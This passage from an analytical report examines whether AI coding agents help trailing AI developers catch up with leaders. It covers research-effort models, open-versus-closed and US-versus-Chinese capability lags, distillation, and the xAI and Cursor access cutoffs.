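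Companies are already moving chips to this use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI judged in April that leading companies had a perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive advantage from running more of the best AIs on their own research, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

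### Using a model before anyone else

A leader uses its newest models before it sells them, and Cunningham and colleagues give a rough idea of what that is worth. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any uplift for engineers. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from Claude. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is

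4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 percent more productivity per point.

This figure is weakly supported. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Staff reported that gain for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points separate two other models. The latest points also probably helped researchers more than the earlier ones did, so dividing the gain evenly among them is doubtful. In a note published by METR, two of the economists describe the paper's calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. If the true gain over the period was 1.4 to 2 times, the range in METR's survey of technical workers, each point added only 2 to 4 percent.

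The figure still helps to estimate the effect of a head start. If the leader runs an unreleased model 3 points better than any the follower can use, its uplift would be 1.09³, or about 1.3, times the follower's. If models improve by 15 points a year, 3 points is about ten weeks of progress. With a = 0.5, the leader's research effort would rise from 3.5 to 4.0 times the follower's, or to 3.8 times at most with the lower figures. A delay of a few months before release therefore matters less than a fivefold difference in chips. But if a company withheld its best models until its lead reached 10 points, it would have 2.4 times the follower's uplift and 5.4 times its research effort.

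A lead can also feed on itself, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when this feedback would sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips:

return to research × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given capability. The return to research is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take it to be 1, since efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, meaning that a 10 percent rise in efficiency adds a little over 0.6 of a point. The condition holds if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. The rough estimate is 9 percent, which is too low to meet the condition.

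By this calculation, the feedback from a leader's private lead has a limit. One extra point raises research effort by 9 percent, which in the long run raises efficiency by 9 percent and adds almost 0.6 of a point. That gain adds about another 0.3, and the gains keep shrinking until the original point has become about 2.4. If each point raised research effort by more than 15 percent, each gain would be larger than the last, and the lead would keep growing until chips, data or something else ran short. The calculation leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader, and it applies the engineers' gain to all of research, though labour is only one input.

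### Points and months

The same numbers convert a ratio of research effort into a capability gap. Suppose the leader's advantage in effort has lasted long enough to make its algorithms more efficient by the same ratio, and the two developers train their models with equal compute. A ratio of 3.5 then gives a gap of about 8 ECI points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 3.5). The table applies this calculation to the uplifts in the first example.

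| Who has the larger uplift | Leader's advantage in effort | Gap | Lag at 15 points a year | Lag at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, by two times | 2.5 times | 6 points | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Neither | 3.5 times | 8 points | 6.4 months | 3.2 months |
| Leader, by two times | 5 times | 10.5 points | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |

Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress from 15 to 30 points a year and gives the leader twice the follower's uplift. The gap would widen from 8 points to 10.5, but the follower's lag would fall from 6.4 months to 4.2.

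The measure that matters depends on what people use the models for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that published conclusions about whether cheaper open models are catching up with expensive proprietary ones depend on how one values different levels of capability. For a task that needs only a fixed level of skill, such as drafting a routine contract, the gap stops mattering once both models reach that level. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, the gap between their models may decide who wins.

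### What a follower can learn from the leader

A follower that learned nothing from the leader could still repeat the leader's progress as chips became plentiful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose research speed doubles when its research compute quadruples, as in the formula with a = 0.5. In its scenario, compute also quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the same path by using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. By the same reasoning, a follower that always has a quarter of the leader's compute would trail by a year, and one with a tenth would trail by 20 months. Real lags are often shorter, which suggests that followers either use their chips better or benefit from the leaders' work.

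The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic argument that a country that industrialises late can grow faster than the pioneers did, because it can adopt machines and methods that others have already paid to develop. But Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company can use outside knowledge only if it already knows enough to recognise what is valuable, take it in and apply it. They called this ability absorptive capacity, and argued that a company builds it largely by doing its own research. A published method is therefore of little use to an AI developer that can't tell why its attempt to reproduce the method failed.

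*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts copying into a formula:

change in gap = leader's speed − follower's own speed − d × gap

Here d is the rate at which knowledge spreads. Followers copy faster when the gap is wider, because there is more to copy. Followers with more absorptive capacity should have a higher d. In the paper's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace, so if the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower gains about 2 by itself. If the gap is 8 points and d is about 1.6, the follower also copies about 13 points a year, and the gap stays the same.

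If AI doubles the speed of research at both developers but not the speed of copying, the gap grows to 16 points and the lag stays at 6.4 months. If copying also becomes twice as fast, the gap stays at 8 points and the lag halves. So AI's effect on the gap depends on whether it speeds up copying as much as research. Coding agents are good at reproducing published methods, as Suwannik's eleven papers suggest, but they can't shorten the wait for the leader to publish or release a model.

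Copying alone never puts a follower ahead, so in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. The paper's formula also gives the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In the paper's example, this is about 15 months, more than twice the lag, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The lag therefore understates how long a follower would need to reach a leader that had paused.

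Leaderboards provide some evidence of selective catching up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that 10 of 12 developers improve more in the categories of ability where they lagged behind the best. Some of this could be regression to the mean, as with workers sorted by past performance. The result also concerns each developer's weak categories, so it doesn't establish that weak developers gain on strong ones overall.

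### Three routes for developers with less compute

Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete. A gap of that size is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, did together. The smaller developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' models. Each route helps it catch up only if it benefits developers with little compute much more than those with a lot. If a new method makes both twice as efficient, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. The same condition applies to AI assistance, which leaves the gap unchanged if it helps both developers equally.

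Limited resources can encourage invention, and DeepSeek has produced influential methods. A risky idea that fails also costs less in a small training run than in a huge one. But testing ideas takes compute, and leading labs can pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks invention is more likely to favour the leaders.

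Followers can copy leaders' ideas, which spread through gossip, job moves and public clues. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's performance within seven months of its release, with little public information, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their methods. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap.

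MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that copying doesn't remove the cost of research. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests another reason for the spending, which is that a company may need to run its own experiments to copy well.

*Training on the leaders' models.* In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Epoch AI finds this route the most promising and says it could cut the compute needed several-fold. It doesn't need much data. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones with about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

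The savings shrink when the student model is too small. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent. A distilled model with nearly as many parameters as R1 uses at a time scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion, a twenty-fifth as many, scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks than in general use. By the earlier conversion of 6.5 points, and if training compute counts the same way as efficiency, a tenfold gap in training compute corresponds to about 15 ECI points, and a threefold saving recovers about 7 of them.

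Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, though it says the evidence is limited and a breakthrough could change the result. The leaders could also limit distillation by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for chosen customers.

A follower could also use the leader's own models to do its research. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, a set of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid for any of the research in between. On this argument, the more of the research a model can do, the more its release helps followers.

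Whitfill also gives the likely reply, that a leader could use its best general agents internally and sell only weaker agents, narrow ones, or the products its agents make. A rival could still end the lead by stealing the model. The catch-up argument also leaves out compute. A follower with GPT-8 would need enough chips to run it as a researcher, test its ideas and train its successor, so the argument is strongest for a rival with nearly as many chips as the leader.

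### Leads that become permanent

Chan and colleagues worry that a very rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research could let a state turn "a modest lead in military R&D or operations into a decisive one", for example in cyberspace. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about companies, that if progress accelerated sharply, small differences in technical skill between developers could become large differences in what their models can do and in their power over the world. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power.

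Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, models when a lead lasts. The competitors are two economic blocs rather than two developers, and the model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Its core is a pair of equations, shown here without the terms for the initial head start and for shortages of hardware:

change in technology gap = s × technology gap + b × deployment gap

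change in deployment gap = r × technology gap + m × deployment gap

The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two blocs use AI. When s and m are negative, each gap would shrink on its own, because rivals imitate and markets fill up. An s of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years, and a follower with more absorptive capacity would have a more negative s. The terms b and r push the gaps wider, because the leader learns from wide use how to improve its technology, and better technology leads to wider use. If b × r is greater than s × m, the gaps grow even when s and m are negative.

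When s and m are both negative, an early lead grows if b × r is larger than s × m and disappears if it is smaller. With s and m both at −0.2 and b and r both at 0.9, b × r is 0.81 and s × m is 0.04, so the lead grows. With weak feedback (b = 0.05 and r = 0.1) and faster fading (s and m at −0.25), b × r is 0.005 and s × m is 0.0625, so the lead disappears. If s is positive, the technology lead grows on its own, much as a developer's lead would if each ECI point raised research effort by more than 15 percent.

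Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in only about 20 percent of them. Between 39 and 62 percent ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years hardly affected the chance of convergence. It mainly affected how far apart the blocs ended up when they did not converge.

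These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. Sytsma drew s evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs assumed that a technology lead reinforces itself. In the remaining runs, b × r averaged 0.25, while s × m could not exceed 0.11. Most runs would therefore diverge unless hardware shortages prevented it. Sytsma says that b and r have no empirical precedent and that the results show the direction in which each force pushes.

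The simulations also tested restricting the leader's chips and its ability to expand once its income reached five times the follower's. The test covered only runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap without restrictions. Medium-strength restrictions prevented that gap in 68 percent of the runs without a self-feeding technology lead, but in 6 percent of the runs with one. The first group had only about 80 runs, compared with more than 1,900 in the second.

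Two developers are more closely connected than two rival blocs. The follower can hire the leader's staff, read its papers and buy access to its models, all of which make s more negative. But companies have a feedback loop between use and improvement too, because revenue from customers buys chips. A follower that pays for the leader's AI speeds up its own research and helps finance the leader's.

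## What does the record of trailing developers show?

Coding agents spread through AI companies in 2025 and 2026. If they helped trailing developers more than leading ones, the capability gap should have shrunk over those two years. Most measurements of the gap compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through a service the developer controls. Open and closed models don't correspond exactly to trailing and leading developers, but the companies that release open models generally have much less compute than those that keep their models closed.

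### Open and closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

The gap in points is the difference between the best open and best closed models' scores on each day, averaged over the period. To find the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open model on a given day and looks for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

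This rule is generous to open models, because one that wins only a tenth of the recalculations passes even though it is probably worse than its rival. It also favors models with few benchmark results, since their wider range of possible scores makes passing easier. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap fits this longer figure better, because Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

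These figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The index also leaves out leading companies' unreleased models.

The lag looked shorter on another general index, run by the company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

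### American and Chinese models

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

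The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. CAISI fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and included two that are not public. On GPQA, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On the two private tests, DeepSeek scored 44 percent to Opus's 60 on rewriting programs in another language, and 46 to 63 on abstract reasoning puzzles. On CAISI's combined scale, Opus 4.6 has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, has more than 12 times.

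A similar dispute followed the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that Kimi K3 came out 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, but doubts that the benchmarks show the gap has closed.

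Government test results published a week after the release pointed the other way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. A model can therefore please users as much as the leaders' models do and still be well behind them on harder work. These tests cover only hacking, though, and the institutes call them preliminary.

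### Cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 later attempted, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even at release. The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes the best open model and leaves out DeepSeek's weaker result on the longer task. AISI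 regards the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models.

Later estimates did not continue the downward trend. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test that asks models to reason about photos of furniture assembly. In October, its *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on a cyber version of the ECI, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI used different tasks, so the two cyber figures don't establish that the lag grew between July and October.

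| Source | Published | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability, since 2023 | 3 months (7 points) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five domains | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test (8 points) |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
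| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag depends on the starting date, as well as on the choice of benchmarks and the treatment of near-ties. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag was more than eight months counting from the release of GPT-5, which it had passed, and five months counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not yet matched. Epoch AI counts from the last date on which the open model would still have been level with the frontier, which gives the shorter lag. CAISI and AISI compare release dates, which gives longer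 lags whenever the frontier does not advance for a while after a release.

*How far behind are open models?* raises the question of which date a lag belongs to. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same threshold 4.3 months later. An analyst can assign that lag to September, as a measure of how long the lead lasted, or to January, as a measure of how old the matched model was. The second approach can mislead when the leader has just jumped ahead. When AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models, two newer closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had already made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. The four-month lag measures how quickly GLM-5.2 reached the February frontier and doesn't show how long it will take to reach the April one.

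Luck can also lengthen the measured lag. The first model to pass a threshold is often one that happened to score well, and if benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, that model is more likely to be closed.

### What leveling predicts

If leveling were happening between developers, the gap in points between them should shrink. The average gap instead went from 7 to 8 points, a change well within the uncertainty. A falling lag would be weaker evidence of leveling because faster progress shortens the lag even when the gap in points stays the same, as the worked examples of two developers showed.

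The lag between open models and the frontier seems to have shortened between 2023 and 2025. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model, Llama-3-405B, took more than a year to match GPT-4 on one coding benchmark, while DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview after four months, though without fully catching up. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) also reports that the gap narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. Before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year, so a gap of 7 points corresponded to 14 months. At 14 points a year, the same gap is six months. The lag in months could therefore have more than halved even if no trailing developer narrowed the gap in points.

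The data are too imprecise to reveal a small leveling effect. In the earlier example of two developers, leveling among researchers cut the leader's advantage in research effort from 3.5 times to 3.4 times, or at most to 3.1 times. By the earlier conversion from effort to ECI points, this would narrow the gap by 0.2 to 0.8 points, but Epoch AI's interval for the gap is 4 points wide. Even if AI had given the follower twice the leader's uplift, the gap would have shrunk by only about 2 points.

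If the leaders' advantage in compute grew, it could also have hidden any extra help that AI gave followers. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between US and Chinese companies had not changed much, but it had data only on training runs, not whole budgets. It expected American companies' new data centres to widen the gap. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has said the capability gap may already be widening.

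The open-weight series also excludes developers once they stop publishing their weights. Meta, whose Llama models were among the leading open ones, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch AI's table, less than 3 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the highest-scoring model from March. If Meta caught up, its progress counts towards the closed side of the comparison. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much AI agents contributed to that progress, and Meta has far more money for chips than most trailing developers.

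The series is good evidence against a large leveling effect, unless something else offset that effect. It is compatible with a small leveling effect, none, or a modest advantage for the leaders.

### Claude at xAI

A more direct approach is to look for trailing developers that used a leader's model in their own work. The best-documented case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with an ECI of 147.4, about level with a model that OpenAI had released in April. GPT-5 reached 150 a month later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, though it labels its estimates speculative. So xAI didn't trail for lack of chips, which makes it the kind of developer that better research labour ought to help most.

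xAI's staff were using Claude, through the code editor Cursor, to speed up their own development. Anthropic cut them off in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, which relays reporting by the journalist Kylie Robison, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described this as a new policy towards all of Anthropic's major competitors. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products or train competing models. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes Wu's memo as saying "We will get a hit on productivity". He added that it would push xAI to develop its own coding tools and models.

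The memo is good evidence that engineers at a trailing developer relied on a leader's model, and that a senior manager considered it better than the alternatives. However, it is a forecast, and Wu gave no figure. The loss he expected was only the difference between Claude and the next best assistant. If Claude made engineers 1.5 times as productive as they would be without AI, and its best substitute made them 1.4 times as productive, losing Claude would lower their productivity by about 7 percent, even though AI assistance was raising it by 40 to 50 percent.

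The memo also doesn't show that AI assistance narrows the gap between developers. For the gap to narrow, Claude would have to help xAI's engineers proportionally more than it helped Anthropic's, who had the same models and could use new ones before release. Developers at the frontier can also gain from their competitors' tools. OpenAI's staff used Claude Code until Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access in August 2025, the same month that GPT-5 scored more than 5 ECI points above Anthropic's best model.

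xAI's subsequent record can't settle the question because too much changed at once. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* summarises a report by The Information that xAI had trained its coding models on Claude's outputs for months. After January, engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary service, so xAI did not lose access completely. Over the same period, the pre-training team shrank to fewer than five people, four leaders of the Grok coding project left, and an employee accidentally deleted training data, losing two to three weeks of work.

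xAI's access to compute also changed. It merged with SpaceX in February, and Anthropic later agreed to use all the capacity of the company's Colossus data centre, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The Decoder reports that the company was also renting computing power to Google instead of training its own models with it. If xAI's models had fallen behind after January, the lost chips and staff would explain it at least as well as the lost assistant.

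Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX was acquiring Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and that the two companies had been training a model together for several months. If that model does well, the reason could be Cursor's engineers and data, SpaceX's chips, or what xAI had already learned from Claude.

### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and on August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes November 12 as the cutoff date and explains that OpenAI's experience with Musk's companies means it can't be confident SpaceX will keep to OpenAI's terms. Shah and Kalia of Reuters add that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

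The notice mainly affects Cursor's customers, who are mostly programmers at other companies. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), these customers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, though Cursor loses its right to future models. The notice is evidence that OpenAI thinks a competitor could misuse its models, but OpenAI published nothing on whether the models would have sped up research at SpaceX.

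SpaceX has not abandoned competitors' models. In October 2026 Musk wrote that SpaceX would use "the best back end model for any given task", including Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026). That page is on a machine-run site and is a weak source. Musk was writing about the Grok Bot product and didn't mention xAI's research.

### Chinese developers and Claude

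In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and extract its capabilities to improve their own models (Fortune, 2026). The accusation comes from a competitor and concerns distillation, not help with research.

There appears to be no well-sourced report of Chinese developers using American coding agents for their own research. Anthropic restricts access to Claude by region, so anyone doing this would have reason to hide it. Anthropic could probably use its logs to distinguish engineers seeking help from people collecting training data. An engineer gives an agent one codebase and returns to the same problem for hours, while someone collecting data sends thousands of varied requests and needs only the answers.

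### Distillation and other routes

Distillation can help a trailing developer catch up in a way that looks like the effect of AI-assisted research. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is an example of the catching up that needs explaining. It scored 148.2 in January 2026 after training with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier with 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many.

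Part of that difference is expected. By the earlier conversion, Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score accounts for a factor of about 1.3. If training methods improve threefold a year, half a year of ordinary progress accounts for another 1.7. That leaves

11.4 / (1.3 × 1.7) ≈ 5

so Moonshot needed about a fifth of the compute that its date and score would predict. The several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimates for distillation could cover all of this. But Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If the true figure were half as large, the unexplained factor would be about 2.6.

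Factors other than AI-assisted research could therefore explain most of this comparison, though such research may have contributed. Distillation probably isn't the full explanation either. Epoch AI notes that a model usually needs a lot of its own trial and error to learn to reason in many different environments, and the developer has to build those environments. Coding agents might help a good deal in building them.

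Distillation does leave some traces. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. The safeguards against cyberattacks on American companies' models could be the reason, since a competitor collecting answers from those models would get few examples of working exploits. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker results on private tests are consistent with distillation, but also with tuning the model to the public tests.

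Each route to catching up should leave different evidence.

| Route | What the follower gets | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with research work | Labour from the leader's agents | Researchers finish more experiments with the same chips, from the date access begins |
| Distillation | Training data from the leader's model | Scores rise most on tasks like those in the collected outputs |
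| Published methods | Ideas that anyone can read | Several developers improve soon after the same publication |
| Hired staff | Know-how, including tacit knowledge | One developer improves after particular people arrive |
| Compute | More and larger experiments | Progress follows the delivery of chips |

These routes can also work together. A coding agent can help staff reproduce a published method, and a newly hired researcher may know which of the agent's suggestions to ignore. A developer with more chips can run more agents. It may therefore be impossible to say how much of a developer's progress came from each of the five routes, but it should still be possible to estimate what would happen without one of them.

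### A before-and-after test

A developer that gains or loses access to a leader's model provides a natural test, if researchers can compare it with a developer whose access did not change:

effect of losing access = (change at the developer that lost it) − (change at the developer that kept it)

The changes should again be measured in the logarithm of output. Suppose researchers at the developer that loses access go from 10 experiments a week to 9, while those at the other developer go from 12 to 13.2. The first group's output fell by 10 percent, but without the loss it would presumably have risen by 10 percent, to 11. Access therefore multiplied its output by 11/9, or about 1.22. Comparing only the first group's output before and after the loss would give 10/9, or about 1.11.

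To tell whether access to a model narrows the gap between developers, researchers need to know how much the same model helps both the trailing developer and the leader. The leader could measure its own benefit by randomly assigning some of its teams to an older model or a competitor's for a few weeks. If losing the model cut output by 20 percent among the trailing developer's staff and by 10 percent among the leader's, equal access would narrow the ratio between their outputs, at least in the work that the test measures.

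The comparison needs weekly records for each researcher, starting several months before the change. They should include the number of experiments completed, the time from an idea to a usable result, the compute used, and which assistant the person used. An agent can run many useless experiments, so the number completed isn't enough on its own. The developer should also record how much compute its best method needs to reach a fixed score on a private test, to measure whether the research is improving the models.

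Records of distillation would have to be kept separate from records of assistant use. If a company loses its assistant and its source of training data on the same day, as xAI may have done, the experiments its engineers complete in the following weeks could reveal the effect of losing the assistant, but the quality of its next model would reflect both losses.

xAI's engineers seem to have discovered the cutoff when Claude stopped responding, so they couldn't prepare for it, which makes its effect easier to measure. OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' notice, long enough to switch tools before the date and so hide part of the effect. Continued use through personal accounts would hide more. If half of the engineers kept using Claude, average output would fall by about half as much as if they had all lost access.

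The US government's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, may be a better test because it was unrelated to how well any customer's research was going. But a short outage of a new model would measure only a small part of what AI adds. Customers had had Fable 5 for only a few days, according to Sherwood News, so they had little time to build their work around it, and most could go back to the previous model.

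An analysis of individual records could detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one. Suppose 100 researchers lose access and 100 comparable ones keep it, with eight weeks of data before and after the change. If the logarithm of weekly output has a standard deviation of 0.6 and each week is independent of the others, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 percent. A loss of 20 percent would be about five standard errors from zero. The analysis could easily miss the loss of 7 percent from switching to a slightly worse assistant, which would be less than two standard errors from zero.

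Released models' scores are much less sensitive to a fall in productivity. If labour and compute matter equally for research, a 7 percent fall in researchers' productivity reduces research effort by about 3.4 percent, which by the earlier conversion eventually lowers scores by about 0.2 ECI points. That is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, since the 90 percent interval for Grok 4 runs from 144.4 to 154.3. Even if nothing else had changed at xAI in 2026, the scores of its later models couldn't show whether Wu was right about the loss of productivity. xAI's own records of its engineers' work might, and SpaceX now also owns Cursor, the tool through which they used Claude.
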